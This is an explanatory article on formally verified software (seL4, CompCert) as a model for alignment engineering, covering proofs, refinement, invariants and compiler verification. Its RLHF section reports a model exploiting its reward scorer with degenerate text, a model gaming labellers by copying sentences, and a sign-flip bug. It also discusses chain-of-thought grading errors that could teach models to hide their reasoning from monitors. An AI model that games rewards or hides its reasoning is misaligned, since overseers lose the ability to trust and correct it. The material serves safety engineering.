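# Formally verified software as a model for alignment engineering: seL4, CompCert, HACL* and Project Everest

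## What does it mean to prove software correct, and why does it matter for training AI?

Formal verification means proving that a program meets an exact statement of its task on every possible input, with a computer checking the proof. The logic behind it dates from the late 1960s, but proofs about deployed software are much more recent. The best-known examples of such verified software are seL4 (an operating-system kernel), CompCert (a compiler) and HACL* (Project Everest's cryptographic library).

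Alignment engineering is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. These projects are relevant to it because ordinary software trains every AI model, and a small mistake in that software can change what the model learns without stopping the training run. It is less clear how far the projects' methods apply to alignment, because training produces a network of learned numbers that nobody wrote.

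### Specification, implementation and proof

A verification begins with a specification: an exact statement, in logic, of what a program must do. The implementation is the program itself. The proof connects the two by reasoning about all inputs at once, whereas a test runs the program on inputs that somebody chose. The seL4 team shows the difference with one line of the programming language C in the 2010 article *seL4*. Here x, y and z are whole numbers:

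`if (x < y) z = x / y; else z = y / x;`

With x = 4 and y = 2, the condition is false, so the program divides 2 by 4 (C drops the fraction and gives 0). With x = 8 and y = 16, the condition is true, so it divides 8 by 16. Those two tests run every line and take every branch, so they score 100% on the usual measures of test coverage. But with x = −1 and y = 0, the condition is true and the program divides by y, which is zero. With x = 0 and y = −1, the condition is false and it divides by x, which is also zero.

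Any human tester would find these inputs in a one-line program, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having found them all. Random testing helps little, because two 32-bit integers x and y have 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of values, and only about one pair in four billion makes this program divide by zero.

An attempted proof goes about it differently. Take a modest specification: for all x and y, the program never divides by zero. The prover, a person or a tool, leaves x and y as symbols, walks through the code, and writes down what must be true at each division. In one branch x < y holds, and the divisor is y. In the other x ≥ y holds, and the divisor is x. So there are two statements to prove:

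- if x < y, then y ≠ 0
- if x ≥ y, then x ≠ 0

Both statements are false. The upper one fails when x is negative and y = 0. The lower one fails when x = 0 and y is zero or negative, as in (0, 0) and (0, −1). The proof therefore fails, but the two statements describe every failing input, whereas a failed test would give a single example. The programmer can then require callers to pass only numbers greater than zero, which makes both statements easy to prove. Or the programmer can add a check for zero to the code, but then somebody has to decide what z should be in that case.

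A proof rules out only the faults that its specification covers. The same line of C has another fault. Signed 32-bit integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so dividing the lowest by −1 gives a number that does not fit, and the C standard leaves the result undefined. A version that checks for zero would provably never divide by zero but would still have this fault.

Functional correctness is a much stronger kind of specification, which requires the program to compute exactly the stated result. For positive numbers, the specification could be "z is the smaller number divided by the larger, rounded down". The program meets that specification but is nearly useless, because the answer is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Whoever wrote the line probably wanted a fraction, and no proof against this specification would have revealed that.

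### What checks the proof, and what remains on trust

Proofs about real programs are far too long and dull for people to check by eye. A proof assistant is a program, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, in which people or AI systems write proofs and a small core checks every step. Only the core has to be right, because it rejects any proof that contains a mistake. The *seL4* article adds that anyone still worried about the core could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines of code.

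An SMT solver, such as Z3, searches for proofs automatically. To check a statement, it looks for values that violate it. If a violation would require x < y and y = 0, the solver will return a pair such as (−1, 0), which shows there is a bug. If no such values exist, the solver can often prove that, which means the statement holds. It may also run out of time, and harder arguments usually need a person or an AI system to supply the main idea.

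A checked proof about C code applies only to the source text. For the division program to work on a real machine, the compiler must also translate it correctly and the processor must divide correctly. The proof tool's mathematical description of C must match the real language, and the core that checks proofs must be sound. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold of the running system but that nobody has proved. A proof lets people scrutinize these assumptions and the specification instead of the code, which still saves a lot of work if they are much smaller than the code.

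A proof also has a verification boundary, the line between proved code and the code around it. Suppose a team proves the division program correct for positive inputs, and an unproved routine reads those inputs from a file. If the file contains a zero, the program crashes even though the theorem is still true.

### How a training pipeline makes a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model takes in text and, by multiplying and adding, computes probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Programmers write the layout of the calculation, and a training pipeline finds the weights.

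OpenAI ran an early pipeline of this kind that is small enough to follow from end to end. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from GPT-2, a model with 774 million weights that already predicted web text well, and wanted it to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy way. Nobody has a formula for happy prose, so labellers read each excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the best, and about 5,000 such choices were enough.

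From these choices the team trained a second network, the reward model, which gives each continuation a score r. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network currently is. Here it was meant to be low when the continuation that the labeller chose had a high score compared with the other three:

loss = − average of log( e^r(chosen) / sum of e^r over all four )

An optimiser repeatedly calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly. Once the reward model was in place, the team used it to train the language model. The language model generated two million continuations over the course of training. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning method changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely.

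*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes how engineers rebuilt the experiment for Hugging Face. OpenAI's released code splits each batch across eight graphics processors because one could not hold the work. The engineers found that much depends on small choices. When they left out a division by the "temperature", which controls how random the text is, the model drifted from its starting point faster than expected and performed worse. They also suspected a bug in the original code, which shuffles the training excerpts with the same random seed in every process. If they are right, this is a silent error, one that changes a result without a crash or a warning, and the published experiment worked despite it.

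What comes out at the end is the list of weights. Current pipelines have the same parts at a vastly larger scale.

### The reward with the flipped sign

The language model did not train on r alone. If the score is all that counts, a model soon finds strings that the scorer likes and no reader would; one of the paper's unconstrained samples runs "instantly easily easily easily!" So the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a prompt q and a continuation c, the full reward was

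R = r(q, c) − β · log( π(c|q) / ρ(c|q) )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

Then somebody refactored the code, that is, rewrote it in a way that should have left its behaviour unchanged, and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping all of R would normally produce gibberish, since it pays the model to drift away from ordinary English. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty too. The account makes sense if the two flips cancelled on the penalty and left only r reversed:

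−( r + β · log(π/ρ) ) = −r − β · log(π/ρ)

Ziegler and colleagues note that the best possible model for the intended reward has probabilities proportional to ρ · e^(r/β), which means it writes the original model's English, tilted towards what people liked. Reversing the sign of r gives ρ · e^(−r/β), which is equally fluent English tilted towards what they liked least. Labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even when it was cheerful, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening.

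The training run didn't crash, and the researchers were asleep while it ran, so they noticed the problem only after it had finished. They proposed a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker halt the line. It would have allowed any labeller to stop the run.

Verification would have caught the bug before the run began. The specification is one line, that the number passed to the optimiser equals R, and the refactored code could not have been proved to meet it. A single test with a known answer would also have caught the bug, since a flipped sign gives the wrong result for almost every input. The specification would have needed checking too. The paper's printed formula for the reward model's loss lacks the minus sign shown above, so a team that used it as the specification could have proved correct a reward model that learns to give people's favourite continuations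 the lowest scores. The code that produced the paper's results evidently had the sign right.

Another result in the same paper shows a failure that no proof about code could have caught. The team also trained the model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. The model copied whole sentences in 98% of cases for news and 71% for Reddit. Labellers preferred its news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, but OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper, judged the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. As far as anyone knows, the software computed the reward it was supposed to, but that reward was the wrong one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) had already described this fault as misspecifying the reward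 function.

Coding errors in reward software have continued since 2019. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Developers try to keep this reasoning out of the reward, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide the rest. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected two earlier models. Anthropic did not think its errors posed significant safety risks in this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. OpenAI then used a new automated system and found that it had made the same kind of mistake in training several released models. Its *Investigating the consequences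 of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports no clear loss in how well the reasoning could be monitored, though OpenAI could not rule out subtler effects.

The argument for proof over testing is stronger for this kind of error. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that an audit of 100 random reward inputs would probably have caught the 8% error. The chance of missing it is about one in 4,000, provided the auditor knows what to look for. But an earlier error at Anthropic had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, and the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. A proof that changing the reasoning never changes the reward would cover every input, including the rare cases, just as a proof that a program never divides by zero does.

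### Three objects of proof

Anyone who wants to prove something about AI training has to decide whether the theorem is about the training code, a property of the training process, or the trained network. Each needs a different kind of proof.

The training code is a program that people wrote. A theorem about it has the same form as one about the division example, namely that for every input, this function returns R. The seL4, CompCert and Everest teams prove statements of this kind, although the code may be much larger and messier.

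A property of the training process concerns what the code produces when it runs. One small theorem in this area is that the expression ρ · e^(r/β) identifies the model that would earn the most reward for a given penalty, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find that model. When Ziegler and colleagues compared a trained model with this optimum on a simplified task, they measured a significant gap after two million continuations, which longer training largely closed. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model. Proofs about the training process need probability theory and the mathematics of optimisation, and correct code is only one of their premises.

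The trained network is a fixed list of numbers, and a theorem about it might be that no prompt will make it write sexually explicit text. Every step of its calculation is known, so there is an implementation to reason about, although its 774 million weights lack the readable structure of if and else statements. The specification is harder. Nobody has written "sexually explicit" or "positive and happy" as a formula, and people don't agree closely enough for their judgments to replace one. Even two of the paper's own authors, asked to pick the happiest of four continuations, made the same choice only about 60% of the time.

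## How was the seL4 kernel proved correct down to its machine code?

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unrestricted access to memory and devices. The hardware can protect ordinary programs from one another but not from the kernel, so a single kernel bug can crash or expose everything on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel reduces the amount of code that runs in privileged mode by moving file systems, network code and device drivers into ordinary programs. It keeps only the few jobs that need its privileges. seL4 is a microkernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines, according to the 2026 article *seL4* by Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's creators.

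seL4 shares the processor among threads (the separate strands of running programs), controls which memory each program can reach, and passes messages between programs. It also checks permissions by means of capabilities. A capability is a token, stored in the kernel, that gives a program particular rights over one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel. A program with no capability for an object can't use it.

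A small kernel can still be complex. Klein, Andronick and colleagues note in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) that radically reducing a kernel's size leaves the remaining parts highly dependent on one another. A proof about one part therefore usually needs facts about many of the others.

### Four descriptions of the same kernel

The proof links four descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one above it:

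- The abstract specification describes what every call does, without describing how. It took 4,900 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle in 2009.
- The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures, in 13,000 lines.
- The C code, 8,700 lines in 2009, is what the programmers maintain.
- The binary is the string of numbers that the processor runs.

The executable specification began as a working prototype meant to suit both kernel programmers and people who write proofs. Kernel programmers usually build upwards from the hardware, while people who write proofs prefer to work downwards from a simple model. The seL4 team, at the Australian research centre NICTA and UNSW Sydney, wrote the prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and ran real user programs on it with a simulated processor. A tool then translated the prototype into Isabelle.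 A mistake in this translation couldn't invalidate the final theorem, because the theorem relates the Isabelle version, not the Haskell one, to the C code.

The programmers rewrote the kernel in C by hand because Haskell programs need a support system much bigger than seL4, with automatic memory management that doesn't suit real-time use. C also let the team optimize more for speed. To keep the proof manageable, they avoided some features of C, including `goto`, calls through function pointers, and taking the address of a local variable. They also designed the kernel to run with interrupts switched off except at a few chosen points, so that almost nothing else can happen during a kernel call.

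### Following one call through the layers

Refinement links each description to the more abstract one above it, which must allow everything the detailed version can do. One example is the yield call, which a program makes to give up the processor. The kernel must then choose which thread runs next.

The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which is a placeholder for when there is no work. The specification leaves this choice open on purpose so that programmers can change the scheduling method later.

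The executable specification removes the choice. The kernel keeps a queue of threads for each priority, searches from the highest priority to the lowest, and runs the first ready thread. If it meets a blocked thread, it takes that thread out of the queue. It picks the idle thread only when the search finds no ready thread. In C, the queues become an array of linked lists, in which each thread's record holds the memory addresses of its neighbours.

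The proof that one version refines the other is a simulation argument. It starts with a relation R, which defines when an abstract state σ and a detailed state s describe the same situation. For this example, R can require that the same threads exist in both and that each is ready in both or blocked in both. The team then has to prove, for every possible step:

if R(σ, s) holds and the detailed kernel can move from s to s′, then the abstract kernel can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

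Suppose thread A has priority 200, thread B has priority 100, and both are ready, while thread C is waiting for a message. The detailed kernel searches its queues, finds A and runs it. The abstract kernel may run A, B or the idle thread, so it has a matching step, and afterwards the two states correspond again. If a coding error had made the detailed kernel run C, the proof would have failed because no abstract step would have matched. The real proof represents the states symbolically, so it covers every arrangement of threads.

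If R holds when the kernel starts and every step preserves it, then R holds for as long as the kernel runs. The original proof let ordinary programs, which run between kernel calls, change any memory they could access in any way, so the theorem covers buggy and hostile programs without anyone having to describe them.

The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. In the C proof, the relation also has to connect a queue with the chain of addresses that represents it in memory. Each use of an address requires an extra proof that the address isn't null and is properly aligned. The theorem implies that the kernel never crashes and that every call eventually returns, if the proof's assumptions hold.

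The yield example also shows how weak an abstract specification can be. A useless kernel that always ran the idle thread would satisfy this part of it. The proof against the executable specification rules that kernel out, because there the idle thread runs only if no other thread can. But the abstract specification alone doesn't guarantee that high-priority threads run first.

### Invariants

The simulation argument often depends on facts about the current state that don't follow from R. For example, when the C code takes an entry from a queue and treats it as a thread record, the argument depends on every entry in every queue pointing to a thread record. A fact like this is called an invariant because it is true in every state the kernel can reach. The team proves an invariant by showing that if it is true before an operation, it is still true afterward, for every operation.

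The proof is difficult because it must cover every operation in the kernel. Even a function unrelated to scheduling could accidentally overwrite part of a queue, so the proof must show that none does. Some operations also break an invariant temporarily, for example when code has linked a new entry to one neighbour but not yet to the other, and the proof must show that they restore it in time. The team proved over 150 invariants, most of them connected with others. According to the original 2009 paper, *seL4*, proving the invariants took 80% of the effort in the proof between the two specifications, and the simulation argument took the rest.

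A later change to the scheduler shows what an invariant is for. The original queues could contain blocked threads, and in the worst case the kernel had to clear out every thread in the system before it found one to run. The team removed this search by redesigning the queues to hold only threads that are ready. The new code is safe only if "every queued thread is ready" is an invariant. The redesign touched almost every part of the kernel that deals with scheduling, and the new proofs took nine person-months.

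The hardest invariants concern the reuse of memory. Before the kernel turns a block of memory into something new, it must be certain that nothing still refers to the old contents. It could search all of memory, but that would be slow. seL4 instead keeps a family tree that records which capability came from which, and checks only whether the capability for the block has any descendants. Three invariants make this quick check sufficient:

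- If an object contains references to other objects, then a capability to it exists somewhere.
- Any capability to an object inside the block is a descendant of the block's own capability.
- If one object refers to another, the second contains a reference that leads back to the first.

If the block's capability has no descendants, then no capability points to any object in the block, so no object there contains references. Objects elsewhere cannot refer into the block either, because the target would have to contain a reference leading back. The kernel can therefore reuse the memory, provided that the operation also preserves all three invariants.

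### Faults found along the way

The proof between the two specifications led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half fixed bugs in the algorithms or design, and the others made the proof easier. Typical design bugs were missing checks on input from user programs and side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation.

Before full-scale work on the proof of the C code began, student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had uncovered 16 defects in the code. Proving the code uncovered another 144. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification, or places that a programmer had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller used the value 0xFF to signal "no interrupt", but a line of code compared the value with zero. None of the 144 was a flaw in an algorithm, because the earlier proof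 had already dealt with the design. Many of the bugs could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

The nine-to-one ratio somewhat overstates the advantage of proof over testing. The 16 defects turned up through ordinary use and porting, and nobody knows how many a determined testing campaign would have found before the proof did. The executable specification is better evidence, because the team had tested it relatively well and the proof still found a surprising number of simple typing mistakes in it.

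The team continued to find faults in new code as they verified it. The kernel has a "fast path", a hand-tuned route for the most common kind of message. When the team verified it, they found that it mishandled a few rare cases. Adding checks for these cases slowed a message from 224 processor cycles to 259, though further tuning brought that down to 227. The seL4 Foundation, which now looks after the kernel, reports in *seL4 Proofs* no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009.

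### From C to the binary

The 2009 theorem stopped at the C code, so extending its guarantee to the machine code meant trusting gcc, a compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, to compile the kernel correctly. It also meant assuming that gcc and the proof used the same interpretation of C, which isn't certain because the language is ambiguous in places.

One way to remove this dependence was to use the verified compiler CompCert. Klein and colleagues tried it, and CompCert compiled seL4 after minor changes to the code. The resulting kernel crashed at first because the instructions to the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one file, relied on gcc behavior that the C standard doesn't guarantee. The team fixed this easily, but the crash showed that a verified compiler doesn't cover every step from C to binary.

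Two other obstacles were harder to remove. seL4 deliberately breaks the C standard in places, for example when it turns whole numbers into memory addresses to set up page tables. As the team understood it, CompCert's theorem covers only programs that obey the standard there. Also, CompCert's proof uses a definition of C written in Coq, while seL4's uses one written in Isabelle, and someone would have had to show that the two agree. In the 2026 article, Heiser gives this kind of mismatch as a reason for checking the compiled code, because nothing guarantees that a compiler and the proofs use the same meaning of C.

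So the team kept gcc and checked what it produced, an approach called translation validation. The check works on one function at a time:

1. A tool works out what the compiled function does, using a mathematical model of the ARM processor's instructions that researchers had tested extensively against real chips. It expresses the result as a function in logic and proves that this matches the machine code.
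2. Other tools convert both this function and the C function, exactly as the earlier proof defined it, into the same simple language of graphs.
3. The SMT solvers Z3 and Sonolar try to prove that the compiled version does only what the C version allows. For a loop, the tool looks for points where the two versions line up, then proves by induction that they stay in step.

Where seL4 breaks the C standard, a checker can't rely on the standard's guarantees, but it can use the invariants that the team has already proved about the kernel's memory.

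With gcc's first level of optimisation, the check succeeded for every function in the original verification except those that deal directly with the hardware, which the proof already assumed to be correct. At the second level, which developers normally use, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. Calls are typically 15–25% slower at the first level than at the second. The team found no compiler bugs, only small differences in how gcc and the team interpreted C, none of which caused wrong behaviour.

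This check removes gcc and the linker from the trusted computing base but adds the checking tool and two solvers. That is still a large improvement, because a soundness bug in these tools would matter only if it hid a real mismatch in this particular kernel. However, each new binary needs its own check.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Since the specification itself could be wrong, the team also proved that it keeps programs isolated from each other. Refinement made this much easier, because many properties proved about the short abstract specification automatically hold for the longer C code.

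Integrity means that a program can't change data without permission. A policy sets the permissions by sorting programs and their data into labelled groups and listing what each group may do to each other group. The integrity theorem guarantees that, from any state that fits the policy, each kernel step changes only what the policy allows the running program to change. This guarantee would be of little use if programs could gradually acquire more rights. A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that they can't, as long as the policy doesn't let one group hand capabilities to another or let an untrusted program control a different group.

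Confidentiality means that a program can't learn what it has no permission to know. This is harder to state, because reading data doesn't change it, so the definition compares two runs. The runs start from states that are identical in everything that may influence program P but may differ in any other way, and the kernel takes one step from each. Information has leaked to P if and only if P's part of the system then differs between the two runs.

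This property doesn't automatically survive refinement. Klein and colleagues give an example in which a specification says only that the variable v1, which belongs to one program, becomes 0 or 1. A programmer could implement it like this, where v2 is another program's secret:

`if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;`

The code is a correct refinement because it always does something the specification allows, yet it reveals the secret. Any choice the specification leaves open can leak information this way. The team therefore wrote a second version of the abstract specification that removes every choice a program could observe, including the choice of thread in the yield example. The scheduler's decisions could also have carried information between programs, so the team changed the scheduler to run each partition (a group of isolated programs) in a fixed rotation.

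The confidentiality theorem holds only if the system builder disables all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers have to check their devices repeatedly for events. It also requires that no partition have the right to destroy anything it shares with another. The theorem doesn't cover timing channels, which leak secrets through how long operations take.

### What the theorems assume and which kernels they cover

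The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that people have to check by other means:

- about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code on Arm, which mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware
- about 1,200 lines of boot code, which bring the kernel into its starting state
- the management of caches and of the TLB, the processor's store of recent address translations
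- the hardware, which must behave as its model predicts
- devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, which must be absent or well behaved

The kernel's own use of virtual memory is a partial exception. The team proved the conditions that they believe make it safe, but the proof assistant couldn't check that the list was complete. All of these gaps could in principle be closed, and the team had verified the design of an earlier version of the boot code. But the gaps matter in practice, as the 2026 release seL4 17.0.0 included an audit of this kind of code.

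The verification also covers only particular versions of seL4. This table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two later results from its *seL4 News*: confidentiality on 64-bit Arm and the C proof of the real-time version on RISC-V.

| Version of seL4 | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
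| 32-bit Arm with virtual machine support | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes, fast path in progress | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | yes | no | no | no |
| 32-bit Arm, real-time version | design only | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | yes, without the fast path | no | no | no |

The Foundation's list of configurations doesn't include the binary result for RISC-V. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) reports it, as does *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group that created the kernel. All these proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core. Verification for several cores is in progress, but a phone or server that used all its cores today would be running an unverified version.

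### Attacks on a drone

DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, paid for SMACCM, an early test of whether engineers could build a whole secure system on seL4. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) describes the project, whose eventual target was a military drone. In 2021 DARPA invited people at the hacker conference DEF CON to "steal this drone". According to Heiser, nobody managed to compromise the system built on seL4.

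This is much weaker evidence than a theorem. It shows that the people who tried didn't find a way in, and Heiser's account doesn't describe what access they had or how long they worked. A successful theft wouldn't have refuted the proof either, because the integrity theorem limits an attacker who has taken over one program to what the policy lets that program do. If the flight software accepted a forged command, the attacker could steal the drone while the kernel still met its specification.

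However, an attack on a real machine tests things that the proofs leave out. The drone would have been vulnerable if its boot code had been faulty, its hardware had malfunctioned, or its builders had given a program more capabilities than it needed.

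## How does CompCert prove that compiling a program adds no errors?

A compiler translates source code, in a language such as C, into processor instructions. Few programmers read those instructions, so a mistake in the translation can easily go unnoticed. For example, the version of gcc that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, and the resulting code returned "true". Such a mistake can put a bug into a program whose source code somebody has proved correct.

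A team led by Xavier Leroy at the French research institute Inria proved the CompCert C compiler correct once, for every program it compiles, whereas the seL4 team guarded against miscompilation by checking gcc's output for one kernel. CompCert accepts almost all of modern C and produces code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. On 64-bit ARM, its code runs at about 90% of the speed of code compiled by gcc at the first level of optimisation.

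### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem, which the team proved in Rocq, relates a source program S to a compiled program C:

If CompCert compiles a source program without reporting an error, and the source program has no undefined behaviour, then every observable behaviour of the compiled code is one that the source program allows.

The CompCert manual gives a slightly more general version, in which the behaviour of C "improves on" one that S allows. Improving a behaviour means replacing an undefined part of it with something defined. The two versions are equivalent for programs with no undefined behaviour.

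The condition about errors means the theorem rules out silently wrong output, but not refusals or crashes during compilation. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show that CompCert compiles the programs people need.

Undefined behaviour is anything for which the C standard sets no requirement, such as dividing by zero. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, give the example of a program that creates a two-element array `t`, with elements numbered 0 and 1, and then writes to `t[2]`. The compiled program may write into unused space and finish normally. It may overwrite the address to which the function should return, after which anything can happen. Or the optimiser may delete the assignment because nothing ever reads `t`, which removes the error. All three outcomes are consistent with the theorem, so a programmer who wants its full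 benefit must first show that the source code has no undefined behaviour.

A program's observable behaviour consists of its input and output, its accesses to memory that the programmer has marked "volatile" (often because that memory controls a device), and whether and how the program ends. Arithmetic and ordinary memory accesses don't count, so the compiler can rearrange them. Running time and memory consumption don't count either, so a compiled program could miss a deadline or run out of stack space without contradicting the theorem.

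A compiled program could also leak a secret through its timing. *Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2025) compares two functions that each return one of two numbers, depending on a secret bit. One uses an `if`, so an attacker may learn the bit by using timing to tell which branch ran. The other uses arithmetic without branching. The main theorem treats the two as equivalent, so a compiler could turn the safe function into the leaky one without violating the theorem. Researchers proved a separate theorem for CT-CompCert, a modified version of the compiler, that code written to avoid such leaks still avoids them after compilation.

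The theorem ends with "a behaviour that S allows" because C leaves some choices to the compiler. If `f` prints "f" and `g` prints "g", a program that computes `f() + g()` may print "fg" or "gf", because C allows either call to come first. When compiled with CompCert, the program calls `g` first and always prints "gf". Choosing one of the allowed behaviours is refinement again, as when seL4's scheduler picks one of several threads that the specification permits.

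A proof about the observable behaviour of source code therefore also holds for the compiled code, provided the proof uses the same definition of C as CompCert. Properties of seL4's abstract specification carry over to its C code in much the same way.

### A proof for each pass

John McCarthy and James Painter published the first proof of a compiler in 1967. Their compiler handled only arithmetic, and Blazy notes that master's students now prove a similar one as an exercise. The students' compiler translates x + 3 into three instructions for a simple machine that keeps its numbers in a stack: load x, push 3, add. The theorem is that the code for any expression leaves that expression's value on the stack. To prove this for a sum a + b, students assume that the code for a and the code for b each leave the right value. The add instruction then replaces those two values with their sum, so the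 code for a + b is right. Larger expressions consist of smaller ones, down to single numbers and variables, so this argument and similar ones for the other operators cover every expression.

CompCert's proofs also work by induction, but C has loops, pointers and function calls, and real processors are much more complicated. CompCert therefore divides compilation into 15 passes, with eight intermediate languages between C and assembly code. Early passes fix the order of evaluation, make conversions between types explicit and decide which variables need a place in memory. The program then becomes a graph of simple instructions, which several passes optimise. Later passes assign variables to the processor's registers, put the instructions in sequence and lay out the memory each function needs.

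Each intermediate language has a mathematical definition, and each compiler pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour. These proofs chain together, like seL4's refinement proofs, to cover the whole path from C to assembly code.

Constant propagation, an optimisation that does arithmetic in advance, shows how such a proof works. Take this fragment:

1. x = 4
2. y = x + 3
3. print y

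The compiler determines that x is always 4 when the program reaches line 2, so it changes that line to y = 7. The proof is a simulation argument, like those for seL4. Here a state of the original program matches a state of the optimised one if both are at the same line, with the same values in all variables and in memory. Suppose both programs are at line 2 with x = 4. The original adds 4 and 3 and stores 7 in y, while the optimised program stores 7 directly. Both then move to line 3 without printing anything, and their new states match. At line 3 both print 7, so their observable behaviour is also the same.

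This step is correct only if x is 4. The compiler gets that fact by analyzing the program, so the team must prove that the analysis's conclusions hold in every execution. Ordinary compilers often make mistakes in steps like this. A version of LLVM, another widely used compiler framework, simplified "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3", which gives the wrong answer when x is 0. The simplification is valid when the first constant is smaller than the second. LLVM did check this, but it compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, which turned −3 into a huge positive number. An attempt to prove the simplification correct would have failed at x = 0.

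The seL4 proofs show that each step of the detailed version has a match in the abstract one. CompCert's proofs mostly work in the opposite direction, showing that each step of the source has a match in the compiled code. This is easier because the proof can follow the structure of the source. By itself, it shows only that the compiled program can behave like the source. But once the compiler has fixed the order of evaluation, the compiled program has only one possible behaviour for any given inputs, so that behaviour must match the source.

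The proof needs one more condition for optimisations that delete instructions. When the original program executes a deleted instruction, the optimised program takes no step, and the two states may still match. If this could go on forever, the proof would accept an optimised program that had stopped while the original was still looping. To rule this out, the team gives each source state a measure, such as a non-negative whole number, that must fall every time the optimised program takes no step. Such a number can't fall forever, so the optimised program must eventually take a step.

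### The register allocator and its checker

A function can have any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage on which its instructions operate. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs both values at the same time. The compiler can represent this as a graph, with a point for each variable and a line between any two that conflict. It then has to give each point a colour, which stands for a register, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If three variables all conflict with each other and there are only two registers, no such colouring exists, and one variable has to be kept in slower memory.

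Finding a good colouring is a hard search problem, so compilers use complicated heuristics. CompCert's developers chose not to prove theirs correct. In 2012, an intern at Gallium, an Inria research team, described the design, in which unproved code proposes a colouring and a verified checker checks every line in the graph. If a line joins two points of the same colour, compilation stops with an error. The theorem for the whole compiler still holds, because it covers only compilations that succeed.

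Checking an assignment of variables to registers is easier than finding a valid one. With 100 variables and eight registers, there are 8¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Checking one of them takes at most 4,950 comparisons, one for each pair of variables.

The checker is also far easier to prove correct than the search for a colouring. A proof of the search would have to cover all of its decisions, such as which variable to colour next and when to move one to memory, and the data structures that track them. The proof of the checker only has to show that if it accepts a colouring, no conflicting variables share a register. It doesn't have to show that the colouring is good, or even that the search will find one. Sandrine Blazy, Benoît Robillard and Andrew Appel proved the search heuristic directly in 2010, and their proof was 4,800 lines long.

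A more ambitious checker covers the whole register allocation pass. When there are too few registers, the compiler must add instructions that move values to memory and back. CompCert's original proved method did this naively, storing each variable that lacked a register after every change and reloading it before every use. That was adequate for the PowerPC, which has many registers, but not for the x86, which has few. Rideau and Leroy (2010), in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, considered proving the better methods a "daunting task" and instead wrote a checker for the results those methods produce.

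Rideau and Leroy's checker first confirms that the instructions before and after the pass correspond, apart from permitted changes such as extra moves. It then works backwards through the code, listing equations that specify which variable must be in which location. Suppose the original instruction is z = x + y, the new one is EAX = EAX + EBX (EAX and EBX are x86 registers), and later code requires z to be in EAX. It will be if x was in EAX and y in EBX before the instruction, so the checker replaces z = EAX with x = EAX and y = EBX. If later code also required a variable w to be in EAX, the checker would reject the result, because this instruction overwrites EAX. Rideau and Leroy proved in Coq that any code the checker accepts behaves like the original.

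CompCert adopted a register allocator of this kind in version 2.0, in 2013. Before that, the intern at Gallium had used an updated version of the checker to test an experimental allocator. The experiment needed no new proof of the search, and the checker would have caught the bugs that the intern had to remove from the allocator. But a verified checker guarantees only that an allocation is correct, not that the search is fast or its result efficient. With the experimental allocator, compiling CompCert's test programs took about five minutes instead of two seconds, and the compiled programs were often no faster.

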